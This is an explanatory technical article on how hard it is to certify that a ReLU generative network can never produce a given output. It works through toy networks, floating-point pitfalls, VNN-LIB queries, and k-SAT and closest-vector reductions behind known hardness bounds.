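# How hard it is to certify that a neural network can never produce a given output

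## Stating what is to be certified

A generator is a trained neural network that turns a list of numbers into an output such as an image or a text. The list is the latent vector, and its length $n$ is the latent dimension. Some image generators take random noise as their latent vector, and text-to-image models take a numerical encoding of the prompt. A generator's range is the set of all outputs it produces on its permitted inputs. People who deploy or regulate generators sometimes want a promise about what lies outside the range, for instance that no permitted input will make the network produce a certain photograph. A certificate is evidence that lets someone else check that promise.

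Certifying that a generator $G$ can never produce a target output $x$ means answering a yes-or-no question called range membership: does some permitted input $z$ give exactly $G(z)=x$? If none does, $x$ is unreachable. Imaging engineers face the same question when they look for the latent vector behind a picture to remove noise or fill in missing data, which they call inverting the generator. In *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, Duman Keles and Hegde (2023) proved that exact inversion takes about $2^n$ steps in the worst case if a hypothesis about logic problems holds. That hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026, so we need a new answer to how hard it is to certify that an output is unreachable.

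### A generator with two inputs

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network stacks such units in layers, each layer feeding the next:

$$G_l(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_l\,G_{l-1}(z)+b_l),$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $b_l$ its biases. Here is one small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden units,

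$$h_1=\max(0,\;z_1+z_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;z_1-z_2),$$

and its output is an image of two pixels, $(x_1,x_2)=(h_1+h_2,\;h_1)$.

The input $(1.5,-0.5)$ gives $h_1=1$ and $h_2=2$, hence the image $(3,1)$. No input gives $(1,2)$, because the first pixel always equals the second plus a nonnegative number. This argument is a certificate, and it covers infinitely many inputs. The range is exactly the set of images with $x_1\ge x_2\ge 0$, since the input $z_1=x_1/2$, $z_2=x_2-x_1/2$ produces any such image.

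An input's activation pattern is the set of ReLU units it turns on. The two hidden units here allow four patterns, and within each pattern the network is a linear map. With both units on, the output is $(2z_1,\;z_1+z_2)$. With only the first on, the two pixels are equal; with only the second on, the second pixel is 0; with both off, the output is $(0,0)$. The network's range is the union of the four resulting sets of outputs. Larger ReLU networks have the same structure, except that $N$ units allow up to $2^N$ patterns.

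### Four things to write down

Suppose somebody claims that a network like this one never produces the image $(4,2)$. Nobody can judge the claim until it fixes four things:

1. the exact function, which means the weights, the number precision and any sampling procedure;
2. the permitted inputs;
3. the forbidden output, or the set of forbidden outputs;
4. whether near matches count, and if they do, how near and by what measure.

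To see how much hangs on each, add two layers to the toy network that do nothing on paper. The first adds $2^{24}$ (that is, 16,777,216) to each hidden value and the second subtracts it again. Let the network run in double precision, let each latent coordinate lie between $-1.25$ and $1.25$, forbid the image $(4,2)$ and nothing else, and count exact matches only. The claim is then true. Depending on the activation pattern, the first pixel equals $2z_1$, $z_1+z_2$, $z_1-z_2$ or 0, and none of these can exceed 2.5. (Rounding in double precision moves them by less than a hundred-millionth.) Now change one item and leave the other three alone:

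| Item changed | New value | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Function | single precision instead of double | $(1.25,\,0)$ gives $(4,2)$ |
| Permitted inputs | coordinates up to 2 instead of 1.25 | $(2,\,0)$ gives $(4,2)$ |
| Forbidden output | any image whose second pixel is 2 | $(1,\,1)$ gives $(2,2)$ |
| Near matches | anything within 1.6 of $(4,2)$ counts | $(1.25,\,0.75)$ gives $(2.5,2)$ |

Every one of the four changes makes a true claim false.

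The first row is the least obvious. Just above $2^{24}$, the numbers that single precision can represent are 2 apart. When the network adds $2^{24}$ to a hidden value of 1.25, the sum therefore rounds to $2^{24}+2$, and subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 2. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simpler example, in which $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. By their account, the network on paper and the network on the server are two different mathematical objects, and almost all verification work concerns the one on paper.

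The order of operations matters too. In double precision with rounding downwards, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, so a single input may have several possible outputs. "Unreachable" then has to mean that no permitted input can produce $x$ under any order the hardware might use. For a text generator, the function also includes the rule that picks each next word.

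The set of permitted inputs needs the same scrutiny. If the deployed system draws both latent coordinates of the toy network from a standard normal distribution, about 38% of its draws fall outside the square that the certificate covers. The certificate is still correct, but it guarantees nothing about the outputs those draws produce.

Under the third item, forbidding a single image rules out very little, because changing one pixel by the smallest possible step produces a different image that the certificate doesn't cover. A set of outputs is usually closer to what people care about, but somebody has to define it precisely enough for a program to test membership. "Pictures of this person" is too vague for that, whereas a program can test for "pictures that this particular face recogniser labels as this person", although the certificate then depends on the recogniser.

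The outputs that nearly match an image $x$ form a special kind of set. Duman Keles and Hegde ask whether, for a tolerance $\delta>0$, there is an input $z$ with $\|G(z)-x\|<\delta$. The answer can depend on how distance is measured, unlike the answer for exact matching, since distance 0 is the same under every norm. The toy network's closest approach to the unreachable image $(1,2)$ is 0.5 when distance is the largest difference in any pixel, and about 0.71 when it is Euclidean. With a tolerance of 0.6, the network therefore has a near match only under the first measure.

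There is a standard format for writing such claims down. VNN-LIB is a query language for programs that verify neural networks, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal grammar and meaning. After a line stating the version, the claim about $(4,2)$ would look roughly like this:

```
(declare-network G
  (declare-input  Z float32 [2])
  (declare-output X float32 [2]))

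(assert (>= Z[0] -1.25))
(assert (<= Z[0] 1.25))
(assert (>= Z[1] -1.25))
(assert (<= Z[1] 1.25))
(assert (== X[0] 4.0))
(assert (== X[1] 2.0))
```

The query describes the bad event, and a solver returns either an input that causes it or "unsatisfiable", which here means that no input does. With `float32` (single precision), the correct answer is the input $(1.25, 0)$. With `float64` and a matching network file, it is "unsatisfiable". The language also has a type `real`, which allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers. Anyone who uses it in a query accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it runs. In this example, it would be wrong for the single-precision network. Version 1.0 of the language had no way to state the number type, and many existing solvers assume real numbers. The weights are in a separate file, so the query alone does not identify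 the network.

### One input refutes, every input confirms

Somebody who doubts the claim needs only one input. Run the single-precision network on $(1.25,0)$, look at the output, and the matter is closed.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that refutations are always this manageable for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. They take a network with one list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs, and ask whether some input satisfies both. (A single target $x$ fits this form, with two inequalities for each coordinate.) If such an input exists, then one exists that can be written down in space polynomial in the size of the network and the two lists. This needed proof because inputs are real numbers and might have required infinitely many digits; an earlier argument by other researchers had skipped the step. The proof fixes an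 activation pattern, which makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly find a suitable input with that pattern or show that none exists.

Confirming the claim means excluding every input. For the toy network in exact arithmetic, one can go through the patterns for $(4,2)$ one at a time:

- Both units on: the first pixel is $2z_1=4$, so $z_1=2$, which is not permitted.
- Only the first on: the pixels would have to be equal.
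- Only the second on: the second pixel would have to be 0.
- Both off: the image would have to be $(0,0)$.

That is a complete certificate. With 100 hidden units, the same method could require checking $2^{100}$ cases, more than $10^{30}$. There are finitely many floating-point inputs, but checking them instead of patterns does not help much, because 100 single-precision coordinates have up to $2^{3200}$ settings. Sometimes there is a shortcut, such as the bound of 2.5 on the first pixel, which ruled out all four patterns at once. But a shortcut is not guaranteed for every network and target.

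A search that finds no bad input does not certify that a network has none. Szász and colleagues observe that a heuristic search which approves a network whenever it finds no bad input will approve every network without one, provided it runs the deployed code. It will also approve networks whose bad inputs it missed.

### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to answer a question grows with the size of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the usual measure is the worst case, which is the longest time a method takes on any instance of a given size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, which is time at most proportional to a fixed power of the input length. Exponential time grows much faster. Sixty on-off switches have $2^{60}$ settings, and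 trying one per second would take longer than the age of the universe. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances, as the toy network shows.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Range membership for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic is in NP, with the input $z$ as the evidence. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such evidence, so the opposite question, whether $x$ is unreachable, is in coNP. Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP are both open questions.

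The standard problem in NP is k-SAT. An instance is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of $k$ true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment of the variables makes the whole formula true. For example, (a OR b OR NOT c) AND (NOT a OR c OR d) is an instance of 3-SAT. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try.

A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If the translation is fast, a fast method for the second problem gives a fast method for the first, so the second must be at least roughly as hard. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and so is Sälzer and Lange's reachability problem.

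Reductions also yield conditional lower bounds, which are theorems of the form "if hypothesis H holds, no method solves this problem faster than T". The proof uses the reduction to show that a faster method would refute H. Much of this work relied on two hypotheses, both stated in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. Under SETH, any advantage over trying all the assignments shrinks towards nothing as clauses get longer.

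Both are false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by an AI model. Anthropic's paper is titled *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. A conditional lower bound that assumes either one is still a valid implication, but it no longer supports its conclusion, which may still be true for some other reason.

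### Questions for a reviewer

Anyone who receives a claim that an output is unreachable can put these questions to its author:

1. Which weights file does the claim cover, and in what arithmetic does the deployed system run it? If the proof treats the numbers as real, what bounds the difference?
2. What keeps the deployed system's inputs inside the permitted region? A region that appears in the proof but not in the code protects nobody.
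3. Given an output, can a program decide whether it is forbidden?
4. How close may the generator come to a forbidden output, in which norm, and why is that tolerance the right one?
5. Does the evidence exclude every permitted input, or does it report a search that found nothing?
6. Can somebody else check the evidence without trusting the program that produced it, and how long does the check take?
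7. Does the argument lean on a theorem that inversion is hard? Such a theorem concerns the effort of deciding whether an input exists, and an output can be very hard to find and still be reachable. If the theorem assumes ETH or SETH, it no longer establishes even the hardness.

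## Turning a k-SAT formula into a network

A fast method for deciding range membership would also be a fast method for k-SAT. A reduction turns any k-SAT formula into a network and a target that is in the network's range exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Lei, Jalal and colleagues built this reduction for 3-SAT in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019). Duman Keles and Hegde extended it to k-SAT, which gave them their $2^n$ bound.

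### One unit per clause

Give each variable $x_i$ a latent coordinate $z_i$, where 1 stands for true and $-1$ for false, and for the moment permit no other values. Each clause gets one ReLU unit. The unit's weight on $z_i$ is $-1$ if the clause contains $x_i$, $+1$ if it contains NOT $x_i$, and 0 if it contains neither. Its bias is $-(k-1)$, so the unit for clause $j$ computes

$$u_j=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_i w_{ji}z_i-(k-1)\Bigr).$$

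A false literal (a variable or its negation) adds 1 to the weighted sum and a true one subtracts 1. If all $k$ literals are false, the sum is $k$ and the unit outputs 1. If at least one is true, the sum is at most $k-2$, so the bias pushes it below zero and the unit outputs 0. For example, the clause (a OR b OR NOT c) gets the weights $-1,-1,+1$ and the bias $-2$, and its unit outputs 1 only when a and b are false and c is true.

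A second layer adds up the outputs of the clause units, so the network's output is the number of unsatisfied clauses. The target output is 0, which some choice of $\pm1$ inputs produces exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

With $k=3$ this is Lei and colleagues' network, and it shows that inverting a two-layer network with $\pm1$ inputs is NP-hard. A single layer is much easier, as they also showed. Each positive pixel then gives a linear equation in $z$ and each zero pixel gives a linear inequality, so one linear program settles the matter. A second layer spoils this because the inputs that produce a given output no longer form a convex set. In their example, the network

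$$G(z)=\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,z_1+2z_2)-\max(0,3z_1+z_2)\bigr)$$

gives 1 at $(-1,1)$ and at $(1,3)$, but 2 at the midpoint $(0,2)$.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm (if P and NP differ), but not one that takes $2^{\sqrt n}$ or $2^{n/20}$ steps, as Aggarwal, Bennett and colleagues (2019) point out for a different problem in *Fine-grained hardness of CVP(P)*. To get a specific exponent, Duman Keles and Hegde relied on the fact that Lei and colleagues' construction turns a formula with $n$ variables into a network with exactly $n$ latent coordinates. Any lower bound for formulas therefore applies to networks with the same exponent. If the network had needed $2n$ coordinates, a bound of $2^n$ for formulas would have become a bound for networks with an exponent of only half the latent dimension.

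They also had to replace 3 by $k$. Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, describes a randomised algorithm of Schöning's that solves k-SAT in about $(2k/(k+1))^n$ steps. That is $1.5^n$ for $k=3$, about $1.82^n$ for $k=10$ and about $1.98^n$ for $k=100$. Anyone can read the formula back off the weights of a clause network and run this algorithm on it, so networks built from 3-SAT alone could never have supported a bound of $2^n$. Under SETH, no algorithm could keep the base from creeping up to 2. (The algorithms that refuted it take subexponential time for every fixed $k$, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain.)

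Theorem 1 of Duman Keles and Hegde is the resulting bound for two-layer networks with $\pm1$ inputs. But latent vectors normally have real entries, and the two-layer network fails completely on real inputs.

### Real inputs slip between the corners

Take the formula

(x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x2).

Each of the four possible assignments violates exactly one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. (It is a 2-SAT formula, and 2-SAT is easy, but it is small enough to show what goes wrong.) With $k=2$ the bias is $-1$, and the clause units are

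$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\max(0,-z_1-z_2-1), & u_2&=\max(0,-z_1+z_2-1),\\ u_3&=\max(0,\;z_1-z_2-1), & u_4&=\max(0,\;z_1+z_2-1).\end{aligned}$$

| Input $(z_1,z_2)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | $u_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

All four corners give 1, as they should, but $(0,0)$ gives the target output, 0, even though it doesn't correspond to any assignment. Every other point with $|z_1|+|z_2|\le1$ also gives 0. In any clause network with $k\ge2$, the all-zero input leaves each unit with only its negative bias, so the output is 0 for every formula. Over the real numbers, the answer to the two-layer question is therefore always "yes", whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

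The network needs some way to reject inputs that are not corners. The absolute values do the job once the coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, because $|z_1|+\dots+|z_n|$ then reaches $n$ only if every coordinate is exactly 1 or $-1$. So the construction first clamps each coordinate to that interval,

$$v_i=\min(\max(z_i,-1),\,1),$$

then applies the clause units to the $v_i$, and reports $\sum_i|v_i|$ as a second output. The new target is $(0,n)$.

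Without the clamp, the network could hit the target even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose we add a third variable and the clause (x1 OR x3) to the formula above, which is still unsatisfiable afterward. The input $(0,0,3)$ would switch off all five clause units, and its absolute values would add up to 3, so the unclamped network would output the target $(0,3)$. With the clamp, the third coordinate counts as 1, so the second output is only 1.

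Katz and colleagues made a mistake in this step in an earlier hardness proof. They used a small subnetwork that was supposed to accept an input $x$ between 0 and 1 only if it was within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. It computed $\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x+\varepsilon-1)$ and accepted results between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Sälzer and Lange noticed that $x=2\varepsilon$ gives 0 and therefore passes, and that for $\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$ every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes. They replaced it with $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$, which is 0 only at 0 and 1.

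### The four-layer network in full

Lei and colleagues and Duman Keles and Hegde describe the clamping layers and the second output a little loosely. The first layer is supposed to output $\max(z_i,-1)$, which can be negative, whereas a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number. Two nodes in the third layer are supposed to compute $\sum_i\max(v_i,0)$ and $\sum_i-\min(v_i,0)$, but each of these is a sum of $n$ separate ReLU terms, which a single unit cannot compute. Both problems have simple repairs. An offset keeps the clamped values nonnegative, and $2n$ units replace the two nodes:

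| Layer | Number of units | Each unit computes | Which equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n$ | $a_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i+1)$ | $\max(z_i,-1)+1$ |
| 2 | $n$ | $c_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-a_i)$ | $1-v_i$ |
| 3 | $m$, one per clause | $u_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\sum_i w_{ji}(1-c_i)-(k-1)\bigr)$ | the clause unit at $v$ |
| 3 | $n$ | $p_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-c_i)$ | $\max(v_i,0)$ |
| 3 | $n$ | $q_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(c_i-1)$ | $\max(-v_i,0)$ |
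| 4 | 2 | $\sum_j u_j$ and $\sum_i(p_i+q_i)$ | the output |

Every entry is a weighted sum plus a bias inside a ReLU, as the definition of the network requires. The two outputs are sums of nonnegative numbers, so the last ReLU leaves them unchanged.

For the four-clause formula, the input $(5,-0.3)$ gives $(6,\,0.7)$ after the first layer and $(0,\,1.3)$ after the second, which encodes the clamped vector $v=(1,-0.3)$. The only active clause unit is $u_3=1+0.3-1=0.3$, and the absolute values add up to 1.3, so the output is $(0.3,\,1.3)$. In general, the output is $(\max(0,s-1),\,s)$, where $s=|v_1|+|v_2|$ takes every value from 0 to 2, so the network's range is a bent line. The target $(0,2)$ is unreachable because the first output is 1 when $s=2$. This is the correct result, since the formula is unsatisfiable.

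The same argument works for any formula. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding corner produces $(0,n)$. Conversely, if an input produces $(0,n)$, every clamped value must be $\pm1$ because the second output is $n$, and these values must satisfy every clause because the first output is $0$. This argument relies on exact equality, and Duman Keles and Hegde use other constructions when near matches are also accepted.

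Generators whose latent coordinates already lie in a fixed interval need no clamp, so the network can be shallower. Sälzer and Lange restrict the inputs to $[0,1]$ and use a single hidden layer of $2n+m$ units and one output. In the $\pm1$ notation, their output is $\sum_i|z_i|-\sum_j u_j$ and the target is $n$. For the four-clause formula, the output is $\min(s,1)$, which never reaches the target of 2. Confining the latent vector to a box therefore does not by itself make the worst case easy.

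### Keeping the width proportional to n

Theorem 2 of Duman Keles and Hegde applies to four-layer networks of width $O(n)$, so no layer has more than a constant times $n$ units. But the third layer has one unit for each clause. There are $2^k\binom nk$ different clauses with $k$ literals on $n$ variables, which is of order $n^k$, and the construction allows a formula to use most of them. With 100 variables, a 3-SAT formula can have 1,293,600 clauses.

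The sparsification lemma, which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane published in 1998, closes this gap, though the paper doesn't mention it. *On Problems as Hard as CNFSAT* (2011) gives a version in which, for every $k$ and every $\eta>0$, one can rewrite any k-SAT formula as an OR of at most $2^{\eta n}$ formulas, each with at most $Cn$ clauses, where $C$ depends only on $k$ and $\eta$. The rewriting takes $2^{\eta n}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor.

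The lemma works by branching on whatever many clauses have in common. Suppose a thousand clauses have the form (x1 OR a OR b), with different a and b in each. An assignment that satisfies them all either makes x1 true, which satisfies all thousand, or satisfies all thousand shorter clauses (a OR b). The algorithm writes one formula for each case and repeats the process until no literal appears in too many clauses. Each branch removes or shortens many clauses at once, which keeps the number of branches small.

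Now suppose that some algorithm decided range membership in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps for all four-layer networks of width $O(n)$. Given any k-SAT formula:

1. Sparsify it with $\eta=\varepsilon/2$, which gives at most $2^{\varepsilon n/2}$ formulas with at most $Cn$ clauses each.
2. Turn each of these into a four-layer network, whose widest layer has at most $(C+2)n$ units. (Sparsification can produce clauses with fewer than $k$ literals. A clause with $r$ literals gets the bias $-(r-1)$.)
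3. Run the algorithm on every network, and answer "satisfiable" if at least one of them can produce its target.

The total is about $2^{\varepsilon n/2}\cdot2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}=2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)n}$ steps. This bound would hold for every $k$, which contradicts SETH. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) states more generally that solving k-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps on formulas with linearly many clauses, for every $k$, is enough to refute SETH.

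However, the constant in $O(n)$ is enormous. For $k=3$ and up to $2^{0.05n}$ branches, the constants in Nederlof's version of the lemma allow a literal to occur in about 330 million clauses of each sparsified formula. Until $n$ reaches roughly 12,900, there aren't that many different three-literal clauses containing a given literal, so the bound excludes nothing. Linear width is therefore an asymptotic result, and it doesn't imply that a network with a few hundred inputs would be narrow.

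### How far the bound is from the best general method

The obvious general algorithm goes through the activation patterns and solves a linear program for each. A lower bound is more informative if it is close to this algorithm's running time.

The number of activation patterns that occur is usually far below the $2^N$ possible for $N$ units. In a one-layer network with $n$ inputs, each of the $w$ units divides the input space along a hyperplane, and $w$ hyperplanes cut it into at most $\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom wj$ pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, review how such counts extend to deeper networks. A simple extension multiplies one such sum per layer, which gives at most $(w+1)^{Ln}$ patterns for $L$ layers of width $w$. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and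 Neural Network Verification*, give a running time for enumeration whose exponent is also proportional to the number of layers times the input dimension.

If the depth is fixed and the width is proportional to $n$, enumeration therefore takes $2^{O(n\log n)}$ steps. Theorem 2 gives a lower bound of $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ under SETH, which leaves a gap between the bounds. Nobody had shown that $2^n$ steps are enough for general four-layer networks.

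They are enough for the networks in the proof. The target forces every clamped coordinate to be $\pm1$, so one can simply evaluate the network at the $2^n$ corners. Compare the numbers for a 3-SAT formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses, whose network has 160 hidden units:

| Way of counting the cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| All on-off settings of the hidden units | about $1.5\times10^{48}$ |
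| Patterns allowed by the layer-by-layer product | about $4\times10^{34}$ |
| Corners | 1,048,576 |

A laptop can evaluate a million corners in seconds, but anyone who treated this network as an unknown function and enumerated patterns might never finish. The difference comes from knowing how the network works, and a verifier usually lacks that knowledge for a trained generator.

### A theorem about families of networks

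Duman Keles and Hegde word Theorem 2 as the existence of a network and a target for which no $O(2^{(1-\varepsilon)n})$-time algorithm can decide whether a suitable input exists. Read literally, this can't be right. One network and one target have one correct answer, and a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gets it right immediately. (We may not know which program to use, but it exists.) Hardness in this sense is a property of infinitely many instances taken together. With the quantifiers in place, the theorem is:

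> If SETH holds, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $C$ such that no algorithm running in time $O(2^{(1-\varepsilon)n})$ decides range membership for all four-layer ReLU networks with $n$ latent coordinates and width at most $Cn$.

The theorem holds even if each algorithm fails, or takes too long, on only some of these networks. It gives no lower bound for a single model, even if SETH is true. For a deployed generator with 512 latent coordinates, one therefore cannot set $n=512$ and conclude that certifying an output takes $2^{512}$ steps.

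Some members of the hard family have short certificates that are easy to find, despite a large latent dimension. Take any formula with a thousand variables and add the four clauses on x1 and x2 from the worked example. The target $(0,1000)$ is now unreachable, and the certificate takes two lines. The second output forces $v_1$ and $v_2$ to be $\pm1$, and at every such corner one of the four added units outputs 1, whatever the values of the other 998 variables.

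The networks in the theorem look very different from image generators. Their clause weights are all $-1$, 0 or 1, and they map $n$ inputs to two outputs, whereas a small generator that Lei and colleagues trained on handwritten digits maps 20 inputs to 784 pixels. But the problem would be exactly as hard if the output were wider than the input. For example, the last layer could output each $u_j$ and each $|v_i|$ separately, with a target of $m$ zeros followed by $n$ ones.

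The specially chosen weights matter more. Lei and colleagues proved that if the weights are random and each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before, one can invert the network in polynomial time with high probability. Trained weights are neither random nor designed to encode a formula, so neither result settles how hard it is to invert a trained generator.

### Moving the formula into the target

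The construction so far encodes the formula entirely in the weights, and the target for $n$ variables is always $(0,n)$. It therefore doesn't cover an auditor who has one network and many forbidden outputs to check. That auditor could spend a long time analyzing the network once if doing so made every later query fast. To show that this can't always work, we need, for each size, a single network whose targets encode all the formulas of that size.

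Aggarwal and colleagues solved the same problem for lattices, which are regular grids of points in space. The task is to find the distance from a given target to the nearest grid point, and the algorithm may process the grid before receiving the target. They built one grid for each $n$ and $k$, with a component for each of the $M=2^k\binom nk$ possible clauses, and used the target to switch off the components for clauses that aren't in the formula.

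A similar switch works for range membership. Build a unit $u_j$ for every possible clause, whether or not the formula uses it. Add one new latent coordinate $s_j$ for each, and let the network report

$$y_j=u_j+\max(0,s_j)\qquad(j=1,\dots,M)$$

along with $\sum_i|v_i|$, which must again equal $n$. The target value for $y_j$ is 0 if clause $j$ belongs to the formula and 1 if it doesn't. A 0 can only come from $u_j=0$, so the clause must hold. A 1 is always available, because $s_j$ can supply whatever $u_j$ leaves missing.

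For two variables and $k=2$, the possible clauses are the four in the worked example. One network with six latent coordinates covers all 16 formulas that can be made from them, including the empty one. The formula made of the first three clauses has the target $(0,0,0,1,2)$, which the network produces from $z_1=z_2=1$ with all $s_j=0$. The only unreachable target of the 16 is $(0,0,0,0,2)$, the target for the complete formula.

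The drawback is that the latent dimension grows from $n$ to $n+M$, which for 20 variables and $k=3$ means from 20 to 9,140. The difficulty still comes from the original $n$ variables, so a bound of about $2^n$ is only about $2^{(3D/4)^{1/3}}$ in terms of the new latent dimension $D$ when $k=3$. For larger $k$, the exponent grows even more slowly with $D$.

In exact arithmetic there is a cheaper way, because one real number can hold any amount of information. List the possible clauses, write a 1 for each clause in the formula and a 0 for each of the others, and read the resulting string of $M$ bits as a single integer $s$. Give the network one extra latent coordinate, and have it copy that coordinate to the output, where the target fixes its value at $s$. Inside the network, further layers recover the bits one at a time. The leading bit, for example, is

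$$\max(0,\,s-2^{M-1}+1)-\max(0,\,s-2^{M-1}),$$

and after subtracting its contribution the network can extract the next. Each bit $b_j$ then controls its clause unit through the bias: $\max(0,\sum_i w_{ji}v_i-k+b_j)$ is the usual unit when $b_j=1$ and is always 0 when $b_j=0$.

The latent dimension is now only $n+1$, so the exponent is almost unchanged. But the number of layers must grow with $M$, and for 20 variables and $k=3$ the extra coordinate must carry 9,120 binary digits, while a single-precision number has 24. This version therefore applies to ReLU networks as mathematical functions, and we can learn very little from it about networks that run on a computer.

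Both versions need a stronger hypothesis than SETH, because the algorithm may now prepare for each network in advance. *Hardness of Bounded Distance Decoding on Lattices in $\ell_p$ Norms* (2020) explains that if only the number of variables $n$ is known beforehand, preparing for k-SAT amounts to having a separate circuit for each $n$. The lower bound therefore has to assume non-uniform SETH, the assumption that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which circuits of size $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ can't solve k-SAT. If SETH is false, non-uniform SETH is false too, since an algorithm that solves k-SAT quickly without preparation also gives small circuits.

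## When near matches count as well

The four-layer network only works if the generator has to hit the target exactly, but a certifier usually wants to exclude everything close to the target too. This is approximate inversion, which asks whether some permitted $z$ satisfies $\|G(z)-x\|<\delta$ for a given tolerance $\delta$. The usual choices of norm are the $\ell_p$ norms,

$$\|a\|_p=\Bigl(\sum_i|a_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

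With $p=1$ this adds up the pixel differences, $p=2$ is Euclidean distance, and $p=\infty$ stands for the largest single difference.

Duman Keles and Hegde prove four theorems about approximate inversion:

| Theorem | Inputs | $p$ | Layers | Source problem | Lower bound | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 or 1 | odd | 1 | closest vector | $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ | SETH |
| 4 | real | odd | 5 | closest vector | $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ | SETH |
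| 5 | 0 or 1 | even | 1 | Half-Clique, Vertex Cover | $2^{\Omega(n)}$ | ETH |
| 6 | real | even | 5 | Half-Clique, Vertex Cover | $2^{\Omega(n)}$ | ETH |

Here $2^{\Omega(n)}$ means at least $2^{cn}$ for some unspecified constant $c>0$. With both hypotheses refuted, only the reductions still stand.

### Finding the nearest lattice point

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations $By=y_1b_1+\dots+y_nb_n$ of some basis vectors. The closest vector problem is to find how near the lattice comes to a given point $t$. Aggarwal and Morolia (2026) explain in *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* that lattice-based cryptography depends on the conjectured hardness of such problems in the Euclidean norm. Theorem 3 uses a restricted version in which every coefficient $y_i$ is 0 or 1. Trying all $2^n$ choices solves that version in any norm.

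For $p=1$, a gadget from *On the Quantitative Hardness of CVP* (Bennett, Golovnev and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2017) turns k-SAT into this problem. Let $s$ be the number of true literals in a clause, and give the clause two coordinates, $s-1$ and $s-k$. Then $|s-1|+|s-k|$ is $k-1$ if the clause is satisfied, however many of its literals are true, and $k+1$ if it isn't.

Take the first three clauses of the earlier example, (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x2), with $y_i=1$ for true and $y_i=0$ for false. The gadget gives

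$$b_1=(1,1,1,1,-1,-1),\quad b_2=(1,1,-1,-1,1,1),\quad t=(1,2,0,1,0,1).$$

| $(y_1,y_2)$ | $By-t$ | $\ell_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,0,0,-1,0,-1)$ | 3 |
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,-1,1,0,-1,-2)$ | 5 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,-1,-1,-2,1,0)$ | 5 |
| $(0,0)$ | $(-1,-2,0,-1,0,-1)$ | 5 |

The nearest point belongs to the only satisfying assignment. Adding the fourth clause, (NOT x1 OR NOT x2), puts all four points at distance 6. A satisfiable formula with four such clauses would have a point at distance 4, so a tolerance of 5 separates the two cases.

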